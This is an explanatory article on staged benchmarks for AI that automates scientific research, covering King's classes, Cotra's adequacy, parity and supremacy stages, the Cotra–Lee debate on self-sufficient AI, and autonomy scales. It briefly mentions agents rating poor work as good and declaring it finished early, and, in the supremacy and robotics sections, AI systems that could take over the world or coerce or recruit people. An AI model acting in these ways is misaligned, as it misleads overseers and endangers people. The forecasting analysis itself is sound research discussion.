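# Staged benchmarks for AI systems that do scientific research without human researchers

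## How research is automated and what a staged benchmark is

A staged benchmark for automated science is an ordered series of defined steps that describes how far artificial intelligence (AI) has taken over research. The lowest steps usually describe software that helps a scientist with individual tasks. At the highest step, AI runs a whole field and human scientists can add nothing to it. AI companies, forecasters and academics have all proposed such benchmarks, but they differ on what the steps should measure.

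Single pass-or-fail tests, the obvious alternative to a staged benchmark, have a poor record. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a cycle in which someone proposes a task that seems to need real intelligence, a machine does it, and people then decide that the task never needed intelligence. This happened with chess once computers could play it. A pass can also mean less than people expected. OpenAI's GDPval is a large set of realistic job tasks that hundreds of experts helped build, and AI models matched industry experts on it soon after its release. The effect on the economy was still muted when Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reviewed the result in 2026.

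Broad labels cause a different trouble. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, was disputing a claim that one of Anthropic's models already amounted to "artificial general intelligence", and she used the quarrel to call for clearer milestones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had made much the same complaint the previous October. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he called the term "hugely overloaded" and preferred to aim at an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and to define what that means. (OpenAI has since announced that it reached an earlier step, the research "intern", as Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, reported.)

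Exact definitions matter most to people who think the event is close. Cotra wrote in a later issue of Planned Obsolescence that someone who expects powerful AI within a few years can double or triple their median forecast by changing the definition. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading AI companies, and reports that some observers take this as a sign that fully automated AI research is on the way. Judging whether they are right requires a definition of "fully automated."

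### The parts of a research project

AI can take over the parts of research separately. A small medical project illustrates these parts. In 1986 Don Swanson published a hypothesis about Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King (2026) treats it as the classic case of a discovery unnoticed in the literature.

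The project begins with choosing a question, in this case what might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. The next step is forming a hypothesis. One group of papers connected the syndrome with thicker blood and clumping platelets. Another group, which different people read, connected fish oil with thinner blood and less clumping. Swanson put the two together and suggested that fish oil might help.

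To design and run a test, a researcher could give some patients fish oil and others a dummy oil for a winter, and have them count their attacks. Analysis means comparing the two groups and working out whether chance could explain the difference. It is difficult because a failed prediction has several possible causes. If the fish oil made no difference, the hypothesis may be wrong, but the dose may also have been too low or the count unreliable. King wants an automated scientist to run further experiments to distinguish between these explanations. Writing up the study lets others judge the method and result, and they can check it by redoing the analysis or repeating the trial. Whatever the result, it usually suggests the next question.

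Swanson contributed the hypothesis. King insists that the literature can only supply candidate hypotheses and that experiments have to decide among them, so a machine that produced a thousand such hypotheses would have automated only one part of the work.

Published surveys divide the research process in slightly different ways. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, use four stages: observation and hypothesis, planning and execution, analysis, and synthesis and validation of the results for the next round. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, start with understanding the literature and end with data analysis, and they expect human researchers to stay central to framing the problem. Checking, at the other end of the process, often gets the least support. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research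 Agents*, examined 24 working systems, mostly for computational research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random starting values or the logs that another team would need to reproduce a run.

### Agents, benchmarks and verifiers

An *AI agent* is an AI model that plans and carries out a task with many steps, using tools such as code, search or laboratory equipment. Ding and colleagues decide whether a system is an agent by who picks the next action. If a person types every instruction, the system is not an agent, however clever its answers are. Coscientist, a chemistry system from 2023, is an agent because it searches the web and technical manuals, writes code to control laboratory robots, and uses them to carry out reactions.

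A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring them. For example, CASP, a long-running test of programs that predict the shapes of proteins, scores predictions against unreleased structures so that entrants cannot look up the answers.

A score means little without a comparison, such as the *human baseline*, the measured performance of people, preferably experts, on the same task. For example, in the psychology experiment reported in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon gave 14 people two columns of numbers without saying what they were. The columns held the planets' distances from the sun and the times they take to orbit it, the data from which Johannes Kepler derived his third law of planetary motion. Four people found the law and a fifth came close. A program that finds it every time therefore scores above this baseline on this task.

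The other usual comparison is the *state of the art*, the best published result on a task. It can be much better or much worse than what people achieve, and it can shift with small changes to the task. Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt BACON, a program from the 1970s, and compared it with PySR, a modern equation-finding program that they took as the state of the art. Given 27 noisy data points generated from a version of Ohm's law, BACON recovered the right form of equation and PySR did not. PySR did much better on larger and noisier data sets.

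A *verifier* is anything that can show whether a claimed result is right. The clearest example is Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof, so accepting the proof doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. Few fields have a verifier as good. Ding and colleagues recount that when ChemCrow's developers used the language model GPT-4 as a grader for ChemCrow, another chemistry agent, GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

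### King's four classes of system

The term "AI scientist" covers very different machines. King, who led the work on the laboratory robots Adam and Eve, sorts them into four overlapping classes.

- An **AI scientific assistant** supports one or more activities under close human direction, such as searching the literature or analysing a data set.
- An **agentic scientific system** plans and carries out computational research of many steps. It may search, write and run code, and draft the report, without ever touching the physical world.
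- A **self-driving laboratory** chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a defined domain, and uses each result to choose the next experiment. Robots that only follow a fixed protocol do not count.
- An **AI Scientist**, in King's strict sense, joins the whole loop together. It forms hypotheses from existing knowledge, designs and runs experiments that could tell them apart, and revises the hypotheses afterwards.

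The last two differ because a self-driving laboratory can find the best temperature and mixture for a reaction without a hypothesis about why that mixture works.

Programs that only predict fall short of this, even when their predictions are very accurate and useful to biologists. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and its public database holds more than 200 million structures. People chose the problem, the form of the inputs and outputs, the training data and the measure of success. The program cannot recognize that a different question would be more worth asking, or design an experiment to determine why a protein folds as it does.

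Other authors define the levels differently. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) separates bounded assistance, execution that humans verify, and automated pipelines from mature AI-led science, which it treats as a future target. Wei and colleagues already place Coscientist at their level of "full agentic discovery", where an AI conducts the entire cycle of discovery. King classifies the same system as agentic but describes its ability to revise its ideas as bounded. A claim that a system "has reached level 3" is therefore of little use unless readers know which scale it refers to.

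### From DENDRAL to language-model agents

Work on DENDRAL began at Stanford in 1965. Its task was to infer the structure of a molecule from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and sorts the fragments by mass. The program could list every arrangement of a given set of atoms that the rules of chemical bonding allow, and it used rules of thumb taken from expert chemists to cut the list down to the likely ones. One of its founders, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, wanted a way to identify compounds on Mars that no library on Earth contained, although computers fit for space travel came too late for the program to fly. Looking back, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, who include the project's leaders, put weight on the choice of a narrow problem with a clear measure of success. BACON, from the late 1970s, took on something that looked more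 like creative insight, the discovery of laws in tables of numbers. Its basic rule is simple. If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other; if one rises while the other falls, multiply them; stop when a column stays constant. Miller and Banerjee show the rule at work on three invented planets, with distance D and orbital period P:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D²/P² | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
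| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 0.111 | 1 |

Orbital distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so the program divides them to get D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. That term rises with P, so the program divides it by P to get D²/P², which falls as D rises. Multiplying by D once more gives D³/P², which is constant, as Kepler's third law states. Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that a later version also recovered the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law, Ohm's law, and Galileo's laws for the pendulum and for constant acceleration.

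In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, Heeffer doubts how much of this was the program's doing. BACON's developers admitted that the first planetary figures "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly". For the law of refraction, which relates the sines of two angles, they told the program to look at sines, and Heeffer objects that this gives the discovery away. The refraction tables that scholars had for centuries were Ptolemy's, which fit a quadratic formula perfectly, so a program that generalised from them could well have arrived at the wrong law.

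Later systems took on more of the work. In 1990 Jan Żytkow and colleagues connected an AI system directly to laboratory equipment, and Adam and Eve later chose and ran their own experiments. Language models then greatly widened the range of tasks, because one model could read papers, write code and operate tools. The AI Scientist (2024) went from an idea in machine learning to a finished manuscript. Co-Scientist and Robin, both published in 2026, generate biomedical hypotheses, and Robin also interprets data from the experiments it proposes. However, Ding and colleagues point out that earlier systems usually had a check built into the search itself, whereas a language-model agent can criticise its own work at length without any independent check. King found in August 2026 that most such systems still relied on human-defined objectives and human-curated data.

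### Three questions that stages tend to mix

BACON's rediscovery of Kepler's law rates quite differently on how much humans still did, how well the program did compared with humans, and how much the result mattered. Humans did nearly everything, since they chose the two quantities and made up clean numbers for them. The program did rather well compared with humans, because most of Qin and Simon's volunteers failed to find the law, though they had the harder job of working from real measurements. The result did not matter to astronomy, because Kepler had published the law in 1619.

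King's scale measures only how far humans intervene. He argues for reporting ability, reliability and scientific significance separately, because a single score would hide the trade-offs between them. A system that works on a question and experiments chosen by people may make an important discovery, while one that works with no human help may produce trivial or mistaken results. Measuring human help also requires care, because replacing a bottle of reagent is different from supplying the decisive idea.

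Many proposed sets of stages combine different criteria. In the scale of Wei and colleagues, for example, the lower levels rise as the human share of the work shrinks, from a tool that needs constant guidance, to an assistant that completes set portions of a project, to a partner that conducts the whole cycle. At the fourth level the AI invents new scientific instruments and frameworks, and the suggested benchmark is a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, which measures importance rather than independence. An agent that made such a discovery while testing a hypothesis that a human had given it would belong at level 2 for its independence but at level 4 for its result.

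## Stages defined by taking the humans away: adequacy, parity and supremacy

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, published on 3 April 2026, Ajeya Cotra defines three stages that show how much a field depends on its human scientists. She uses a thought experiment that compares the field as it is now with the same field after all the humans have gone, and after all the AIs have gone. The stages depend only on how fast the work goes in each situation, so they apply to farming or finance as well as to science.

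The stages grew out of Cotra's earlier definition of "full automation" of AI research and development (R&D), which she published on 14 January 2026 with her predictions for the year. Under that definition, AI R&D is fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She gave this a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026, and in March she still thought that figure about right (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She had said from the start that the 25% threshold was arbitrary, and in April she considered cases above and below it.

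### Farms and chess

In farming, the loss from removing the humans is still 100%. If nobody could do any farm work, seed drills and combine harvesters would stand idle and people would starve. Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90% if the machines were removed instead and farmers had to work like medieval peasants. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because farming depends on both people and machines, so one loss can't be worked out from the other.

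*Adequacy* is the point at which the loss from removing the humans first drops below 100%, because the AIs can barely keep the work going by themselves, however slowly. *Parity* comes when removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing the humans would. At parity, people may still be better than AI at many important subtasks, and removing them would still slow the field. Cotra places her January threshold somewhat beyond parity.

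A field reaches *supremacy* when it would progress faster without humans, as chess already has. A human working with a computer can still draw against a computer, but only by deferring to the machine on every move, so including the human adds expense without winning more games.

### The definitions written out

Let P(H,A) be the rate of progress in a field that has both its human researchers and its AIs. P(0,A) is the rate with the AIs alone, and P(H,0) the rate with the humans alone. Then:

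- **Adequacy** means P(0,A) > 0.
- **Parity** means P(0,A) > P(H,0).
- **Supremacy** means P(0,A) > P(H,A).

Cotra describes parity as a comparison of two losses. Removing the AIs reduces P by P(H,A) − P(H,0), and removing the humans reduces it by P(H,A) − P(0,A). P(H,A) cancels, so removing the AIs causes the larger loss exactly when P(0,A) > P(H,0). In this notation, her January threshold is P(0,A) > 0.75 × P(H,A).

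Four invented cases show how some of the conditions can hold while others fail. P(H,A) is 100 in each, and the numbers are not estimates for any real field.

| AIs alone, P(0,A) | Humans alone, P(H,0) | Adequacy | Parity | January threshold (above 75) | Supremacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | yes | no | no | no |
| 50 | 40 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 80 | 90 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 103 | 40 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

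If the whole field's pace is 100 and AIs alone would manage 2, they would need fifty years to do what the field does in one. If AIs alone would manage 50 and humans alone 40, removing either would slow research greatly, and removing the AIs would slow it slightly more.

The case with 80 and 90 is odder because either group could do nearly all the work without the other. Firing the people would reduce progress by only 20, which passes the January threshold, but switching off the AIs would reduce it by only 10, so the field has not reached parity. The January threshold therefore lies beyond parity only if humans alone would manage less than 75, which is probably true at the leading AI companies. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an investigation by METR, the AI evaluation organisation where Cotra works. METR found that progress at Anthropic had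 been about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast. This would put P(H,0) at around 50.

Supremacy implies parity as long as adding AIs never lowers output, because P(H,A) is then at least as large as P(H,0), and anything larger than P(H,A) is also larger than P(H,0). But adding AIs can lower output. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* describes a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, in which AI slowed experienced software developers down. A later METR trial pointed the other way, though problems with its method limit confidence in it. If humans alone managed 110, humans with AIs 100, and AIs alone 103, the field would have supremacy without parity, and it could raise its output by not using the AIs.

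The same reasoning, applied to the humans, shows that the definition of supremacy has to include a budget. If people could stand aside at no cost, a field with both humans and AIs could always do at least as well as the AIs alone by leaving the work to the AIs, so P(0,A) could never exceed P(H,A). Cotra's chess example uses wins per dollar for this reason. She describes supremacy as the point where people are no longer worth the overhead of dealing with them or the cost of their food.

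Adequacy is a far weaker condition than matching human scientists, and involves no comparison with them. In the first case above, the AIs alone achieve a thirtieth of what the humans alone achieve. Cotra pictures barely adequate AI as tens of thousands of agents writing "huge piles of horrendous slop code" that, over years, might push AI research forward a bit.

Parity compares the whole AI workforce with the whole human workforce, so even this stage does not require any one AI to equal any one scientist. A million mediocre AI researchers could outweigh a few thousand brilliant people. A test of one agent against one expert on the same task is therefore relevant, but it does not measure parity. Forecasters have used the same kind of comparison for narrower groups of workers. For example, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as the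 point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

### Who leaves, for how long, and what stays behind

The formulas don't specify how long the humans stay away. In April, Cotra thought that agents in sole charge of AI research would probably get catastrophically stuck, and that progress would stop within weeks. During those weeks P(0,A) might well be above zero, since the agents could finish experiments that people had already planned, so a short trial can overrate them. A short trial can also underrate agents. Agents that took two years to make their first real advance would fail a six-month trial but pass a five-year one. P(0,A) is best read as the rate that the AIs can sustain after they have used up the humans' plans. If the humans stay away for decades, chips will fail and power stations will need repair,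 so AI research would stop for lack of hardware even if the research itself had gone well.

Taking the AIs away also needs a definition, because researchers have used some form of machine learning for many years, and in AI research it is what they study. Ryan Greenblatt proposes a cleaner version of parity in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). In his version, a field reaches parity when it would do better to fire all its humans than to go back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt gave AI R&D a 30% chance of reaching parity by the end of 2028. He gave perhaps 26% for a much stricter milestone, at which firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%. The two figures are so close that he must expect AI to get from the first milestone to the second quickly.

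Computing power also affects the comparison, because in AI research the agents and the experiments compete for chips. If the humans lose their AIs but keep the chips the AIs ran on, they can run more experiments, which raises P(H,0) and makes parity harder to reach. If a company fires its staff and spends the salaries on chips, P(0,A) rises instead. A fair comparison requires a fixed budget and a rule for who gets the freed chips or money. AI-run research could still speed up with a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

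A limit on chips makes it more important to choose experiments well, which AI agents were bad at in early 2026. When Greenblatt set agents to improve something that experts had already optimised heavily, the agents spent most of their time on small tweaks, and much of it waiting for runs to finish. He argues that using expensive resources better than the top human experts do would in effect require research judgement at least as good as theirs. He thought that was several years away at the current rate of progress.

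A test without humans also needs a way to judge progress. Cotra's January definition relied on benchmarks, which suit AI research better than they suit most other fields. Where there is no agreed score, only the AIs are left to judge the work once the humans are gone. Greenblatt's agents sometimes rated poor work as good and tended to declare it finished too early. A field run by such agents could report steady progress while making very little. A fair test would need an outside check, such as people who return afterwards to inspect the work, or a formal verifier such as Lean in mathematics.

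The choice of scale for P matters less than the choice of judge, except for the 25% threshold. Adequacy needs only a zero point, and parity and supremacy need only a way to tell which of two situations produces more. The 25% threshold depends on the ratio between two scores, so a change of scale can change the result. Suppose that AIs alone score 80 where the full field scores 100. On another reasonable measure, proportional to the square of the first, the same work might score 64 against 100, and the field would no longer pass.

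The definitions give a strange result for a laboratory without robots. Suppose an AI chooses every experiment in a chemistry laboratory and interprets every result, while technicians mix the reagents and load the instruments. The laboratory might produce a tenth of its usual output without the AI, but it would produce nothing without the technicians. P(0,A) is therefore zero however capable the AI is, and the laboratory has not reached adequacy. If its owners installed suitable robots, the same AI could take the laboratory past parity in a week.

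The stages rate a field together with its equipment, so a low stage doesn't prove that the AI reasons badly. A test of the reasoning could remove only human judgement and keep human manual labour. Cotra has discussed an arrangement like this, in which unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and the AI tells them what to do. The chemistry laboratory would do very well on that version of the test.

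### An experiment that nobody will run

No company is going to fire its researchers to test whether AIs can do the research without them. Cotra concludes that adequacy may go unnoticed, since nobody would bother to hand research over to AIs that could barely do it. In April she would not have been totally shocked to learn that AIs had already reached adequacy in AI research.

Parity has the same problem. In the case where AIs alone manage 50, humans alone 40 and the two together 100, firing the humans would halve the output and switching off the AIs would cut it by 60%, so a sensible company would do neither. The experiment starts to be worth running only close to supremacy, so anyone who wants to detect the earlier stages has to use indirect evidence.

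Greenblatt's trials come closest to the real experiment. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on goals, measures of success and infrastructure, then left agents to work on long projects almost alone. Two were very large software projects that might take people between 3 and 30 person-years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was of low quality. On a heavily optimised AI research task, they made about as much progress as a strong human professional would in a few days to a little over a week. He still had to remind them of their priorities and nudge them to keep going.

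This is decent evidence that AI could make some progress alone when success is easy to check. It is weaker evidence of adequacy in a whole field. There the agents would also have to decide what to work on next and how to tell whether the work had succeeded, and Greenblatt had done much of that for them in these trials.

Randomised trials compare people working with AI to people working without it, which gives an estimate of P(H,A) relative to P(H,0). According to 80,000 Hours, Cotra wants many more of these trials, including some that AI companies run on their own staff. But no group in these trials consists of AIs working alone, so they cannot be used to estimate P(0,A), which is needed to determine whether a field has reached any of the three stages.

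A third approach is to list the tasks that make up the research and ask which of them AI can do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after the US government's catalogue of occupations, divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. An average of these ratings would be a poor guide to adequacy, because P(0,A) would still be zero if AI could do every task but one and the research could not go on without that one. The list is more useful for predicting where the agents would get stuck.

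A company could also withdraw the people from one project for several months and observe what the agents do after they finish the original plan. The result would overstate what the AIs can do without people, because they could keep using ideas and tools from teams that still had them. It would still be a closer measure of P(0,A) than a survey or a benchmark.

### Six milestones and their dates

Cotra applies the three stages to two fields, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production covers everything that goes into making and running AI systems, from power plants to chip factories and the firms that equip them. She expects these two fields to set the pace for all other sectors.

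In the April post she expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years. She thought parity might take another couple of years and would in effect put millions of researchers to work on AI, instead of today's thousands. She thought supremacy would follow within a year of parity. The resulting systems could learn new skills from far less data than today's systems, including the skills of running robots, mines and chip factories. Adequacy, parity and supremacy in AI production would then depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

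Her median date for parity in AI research was early 2030, and for parity in AI production mid-2032. Greenblatt, who quotes both figures, put his own medians for similar milestones at early 2031 and late 2034, though his later milestone is somewhat harder because it also covers military conflict. He warns against reading the gap between two medians as the expected wait between the events, because each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, which moves the later median further into the future. For example, his medians for AI R&D parity and for AI that beats top experts were about 3.5 years apart, but he expected a wait of only about 1.75 years if parity came before 2035.

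These dates are from the spring, and opinion has moved since. On 6 November Cotra called METR's report on Anthropic the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She wrote that a naive reading of it suggested much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a milestone similar to research parity will probably arrive in 2027. The milestone is the point at which a company would choose AIs alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

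Supremacy in AI production is the most extreme of the six. Cotra thinks it would entail supremacy in almost any physical task whose result an outsider could check, such as mining ore or sending something into space. Every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

### Self-sufficient AI

Adequacy in AI production closely resembles an idea that Cotra (2026) had put forward on 5 January. *Self-sufficient AI* describes a population of AI systems that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This condition is a little stricter than P(0,A) > 0, because AI systems that built new chips more slowly than the old ones failed would dwindle in number.

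Such a population would first have to maintain its power supply and data centres. To grow, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. Eventually it would have to find new materials and sources of energy, which would take new science. Cotra thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks that is far too soon. He debated Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with Clara Collier for the magazine Asterisk, and gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median was 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

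His main reason is that machines spread slowly in the physical world even after they work. Six years earlier he had written about Starship, whose small robots deliver lunches along pavements. The robots seemed to work well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but they still are not. Replacing people would take humanoid robots much better than today's, and after a good prototype he would allow another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable machines.

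Cotra replied that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. She suspects that poor control software limits their usefulness more than poor bodies do, in which case better AI would make them useful. She asked why forecasters shouldn't extrapolate the trend, as they do for solar panels, if the number of robots kept doubling every year.

If factories started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled their output annually, they would have built about 10 million after ten years and would pass 100 million only in the fourteenth. Cotra speaks of needing millions of bodies, which fits her ten years, but Lee's figure does not fit. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many bodies an AI civilisation needs. The trend is also shaky. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* notes that present numbers are tiny and that most buyers want humanoids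 for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Epoch AI still counts the growth as some evidence, since demand has so far given manufacturers little reason to invest in highly automated production.

Lee notes that a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and break after a few days, whereas a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. Factories would make about 5 million robots in the tenth year of the doubling trend, but if each lasted only a week, roughly 100,000 would be working at any moment. Lee also doubts that robot hands are anywhere near good enough, because picking up an object without crushing it takes fine touch and precise force. Cotra asked whether $100 million could buy one excellent hand. If so, the obstacle is cost, which tends to fall as production grows.

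In the part of his case most relevant to adequacy, Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than a humanoid that can do everything. He thinks people will still climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables, and stand by at a particular mine in Chile for the one task its machines can't do. Such an economy could be very productive and still have a P(0,A) of zero. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could learn these remaining tasks at about the same time, much as language models did with coding, conversation and essay writing.

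They also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, since thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine running. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on much of that knowledge, because chip production limits the supply of AI and automating it would be profitable. She added that sufficiently capable AIs could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee was not convinced that the workers limit chip production, though he agreed that being able to build more factories would be very profitable.

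Cotra's forecast rests partly on the possibility of bypassing humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. Lee would not rule this out, but thought it might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Trends in robotics could not settle this point, because it depends on how quickly a mind far beyond any human's could invent things.

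Lee and Cotra largely agree that the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots are the things to watch on the robot path. Lee would take rapid progress in robotics with very few humanoids as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would also like someone to map the whole of AI production and count the people it could not do without, which she guesses is now tens of millions. Lee accepts that a society in which AI makes the decisions and people with earpieces do the physical work could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. He thinks it would also need tens of millions of people, while Cotra suggested it might need only thousands. The number matters to her because a few thousand people are few enough for an AI to coerce or recruit.

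## Stages defined by how much humans still do: scales of autonomy

Cotra's stages describe a whole field, and nobody can be sure which stage a field has reached without removing its human researchers. Autonomy scales are easier to apply because they rate a single AI system, as people use it now, by how much of the research humans still direct, carry out or check.

These scales are modelled on one from the motor industry. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of automotive engineers, defines six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. The main break is between Levels 2 and 3. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives traffic jam assist as an example of Level 2. The car steers and controls its speed in a motorway jam, but the driver has to watch the road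 and be ready to take over at any time. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is on. A Level 3 system can drive only in certain conditions and may still need a person to step in, while a Level 5 system can drive anywhere.

SAE bases the level on the role the design gives the driver, regardless of what the driver actually does. Adaptive cruise control stays at Level 1 even if the driver stops watching the road, because the driver is still responsible for watching it. The level applies to the feature in use rather than the car, so one car can operate at different levels on the same journey. SAE's summary sheet, *Automated Driving*, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative", so a higher level is not necessarily better.

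*Dynamic driving task (DDT)*, from the British standards body BSI, defines the driving task to exclude strategic decisions such as when to travel and where to go. A person still chooses the destination of a Level 5 car. In science, choosing the question is a large part of the work, so a scale for science has to go further than SAE's. Koichi Takahashi's *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation* therefore adds a seventh level. At its Level 5, a person names the purpose of the research and the AI does the rest. At Level 6, the AI also chooses the purpose.

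Success is also harder to judge in science than in driving. A passenger can see whether the car has reached the station, but a research result may look right for years before someone finds the mistake. A scale for science therefore has to address who decides whether a result is good enough to accept, a question that hardly arises in driving.

### Four scales side by side

Takahashi, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, conceived his scale at a workshop in 2020, mainly for experimental science. The other three scales in the table date from 2026. The one in *AutoResearch AI* appeared in May, and those by King and by Ding and colleagues appeared in August.

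| Level | Takahashi | King | *AutoResearch AI* | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculation. People write the program. | No scientific autonomy. AI does only the calculations and searches that people request. | Human only. | Assistive. |
| 1 | Search in a closed system, such as the game of Go. People supply the search space and the scoring rule. | Task autonomy. AI does one bounded task; people define it and interpret the result. | Human-led, AI-assisted. AI helps with bounded tasks. | Tool-augmented. The model can search and write code, but a person drives. |
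| 2 | Search in an open system, by experiment. People supply the search range and the scoring rule. | Workflow autonomy. AI joins several tasks together; people intervene repeatedly. | Human-verified, AI-executed. AI does substantial work; people decide whether to accept it. | Stage-local. AI completes one bounded stage of research alone. |
| 3 | Hypotheses in a fixed form. People supply the form, a way to build the first model, and a measure of the information gained. | Closed-loop autonomy. AI chooses and runs experiments and updates a model; people set the objective, the possible actions and the limits. | AI-led, human-assisted. People supervise and handle exceptions, without routine checks. | Pipeline. AI chains several stages, from idea to report. |
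| 4 | Hypotheses in any form. People supply the subject and a measure of the information gained. | Research-programme autonomy. AI forms subsidiary questions; people set broad goals, resources, ethical limits and review points. | AI-autonomous. Ordinary research needs no people, though institutions may still oversee and audit it. | Closed-loop. Results feed back into the next step. |
| 5 | Research planning. People supply the purpose. | Open-ended autonomy. AI identifies important problems and pursues them with no human intervention in the discovery process. | – | Open-ended. An aspiration, with no systems assigned to it. |
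| 6 | Choice of purpose. People supply nothing. | – | – | – |

The rows match the numbers only, so two systems in the same row may have little in common.

On Takahashi's scale, a system moves up as people specify less of the problem. At Level 1 a computer can calculate the score, while at Level 2 it has to run an experiment to get it. DENDRAL, with its finite set of rules, is at Level 1. A mobile robot at the University of Liverpool is at Level 2. It ran about 700 experiments in a week and found a better photocatalyst (a material that uses light to drive a reaction), but people had told it where to search and what to maximise.

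A system needs freedom to invent to move from Level 3 to Level 4. Takahashi puts a 2019 system from King's group at Level 3. The system chose its own experiments and improved a model of how yeast responds to changes in its nutrients, but its programmers had fixed the form of the model, and the robot could only switch off genes from a set list and measure growth and a few chemicals. His example of Level 4 thinking is the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers could not explain the motion of Uranus with the planets they knew, so they added an unknown planet to the model and looked for it.

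The AI chooses the question only at the top of Takahashi's scale. An AI that tests any hypothesis a person gives it is at Level 5, above an AI that comes up with its own hypotheses. Takahashi defends this order by arguing that testing an arbitrary hypothesis is harder, because the AI has to understand what the person meant and turn it into a workable plan.

On King's scale, a system climbs to Level 3 by taking over more of the work until it can run a whole cycle of experiments by itself. Levels 4 and 5 depend on which questions the AI can choose. At Level 4, it forms smaller questions within a domain that people have set, and at Level 5 it decides which problems are important. King does not distinguish any level from the next by who has authority to accept a result, although people still set review points at Level 4.

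In *AutoResearch AI*, that authority is the main dividing line. A system moves from L1 to L2 by carrying out work that a person would otherwise do. It can automate everything from the first idea to the finished manuscript and still be at L2, because L3 requires credible results without routine human checks. L2 is therefore very broad, and *AutoResearch AI* splits it into single steps, interactive work and whole pipelines. Coscientist, the chemistry agent that Wei and colleagues credit with the entire cycle of discovery, is in the single-step group.

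Ding and colleagues consider who picks the next action, who judges the evidence, whether the system runs experiments without step-by-step approval, whether it revises its ideas, and how much its developers disclose. In practice, a system's level depends mostly on execution, rising as it completes one stage, then a chain of stages, then a loop. Judgement enters at L4, which they divide into two kinds of loop. In a *mechanical* loop, the system reruns or adjusts its work according to an internal score. In a *validated* loop, something outside the system, such as a physical measurement, determines whether a hypothesis needs revision.

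### Why The AI Scientist is both L2 and L4

Two careful ratings of The AI Scientist, a system from a group led by the company Sakana AI, are far apart. People give the system a machine learning topic and a template of working code. It then proposes ideas, changes the code, runs the experiments, writes a paper and has an automated reviewer grade it. *AutoResearch AI* rates the system L2, while Ding and colleagues rate it L4, the highest level they give any system.

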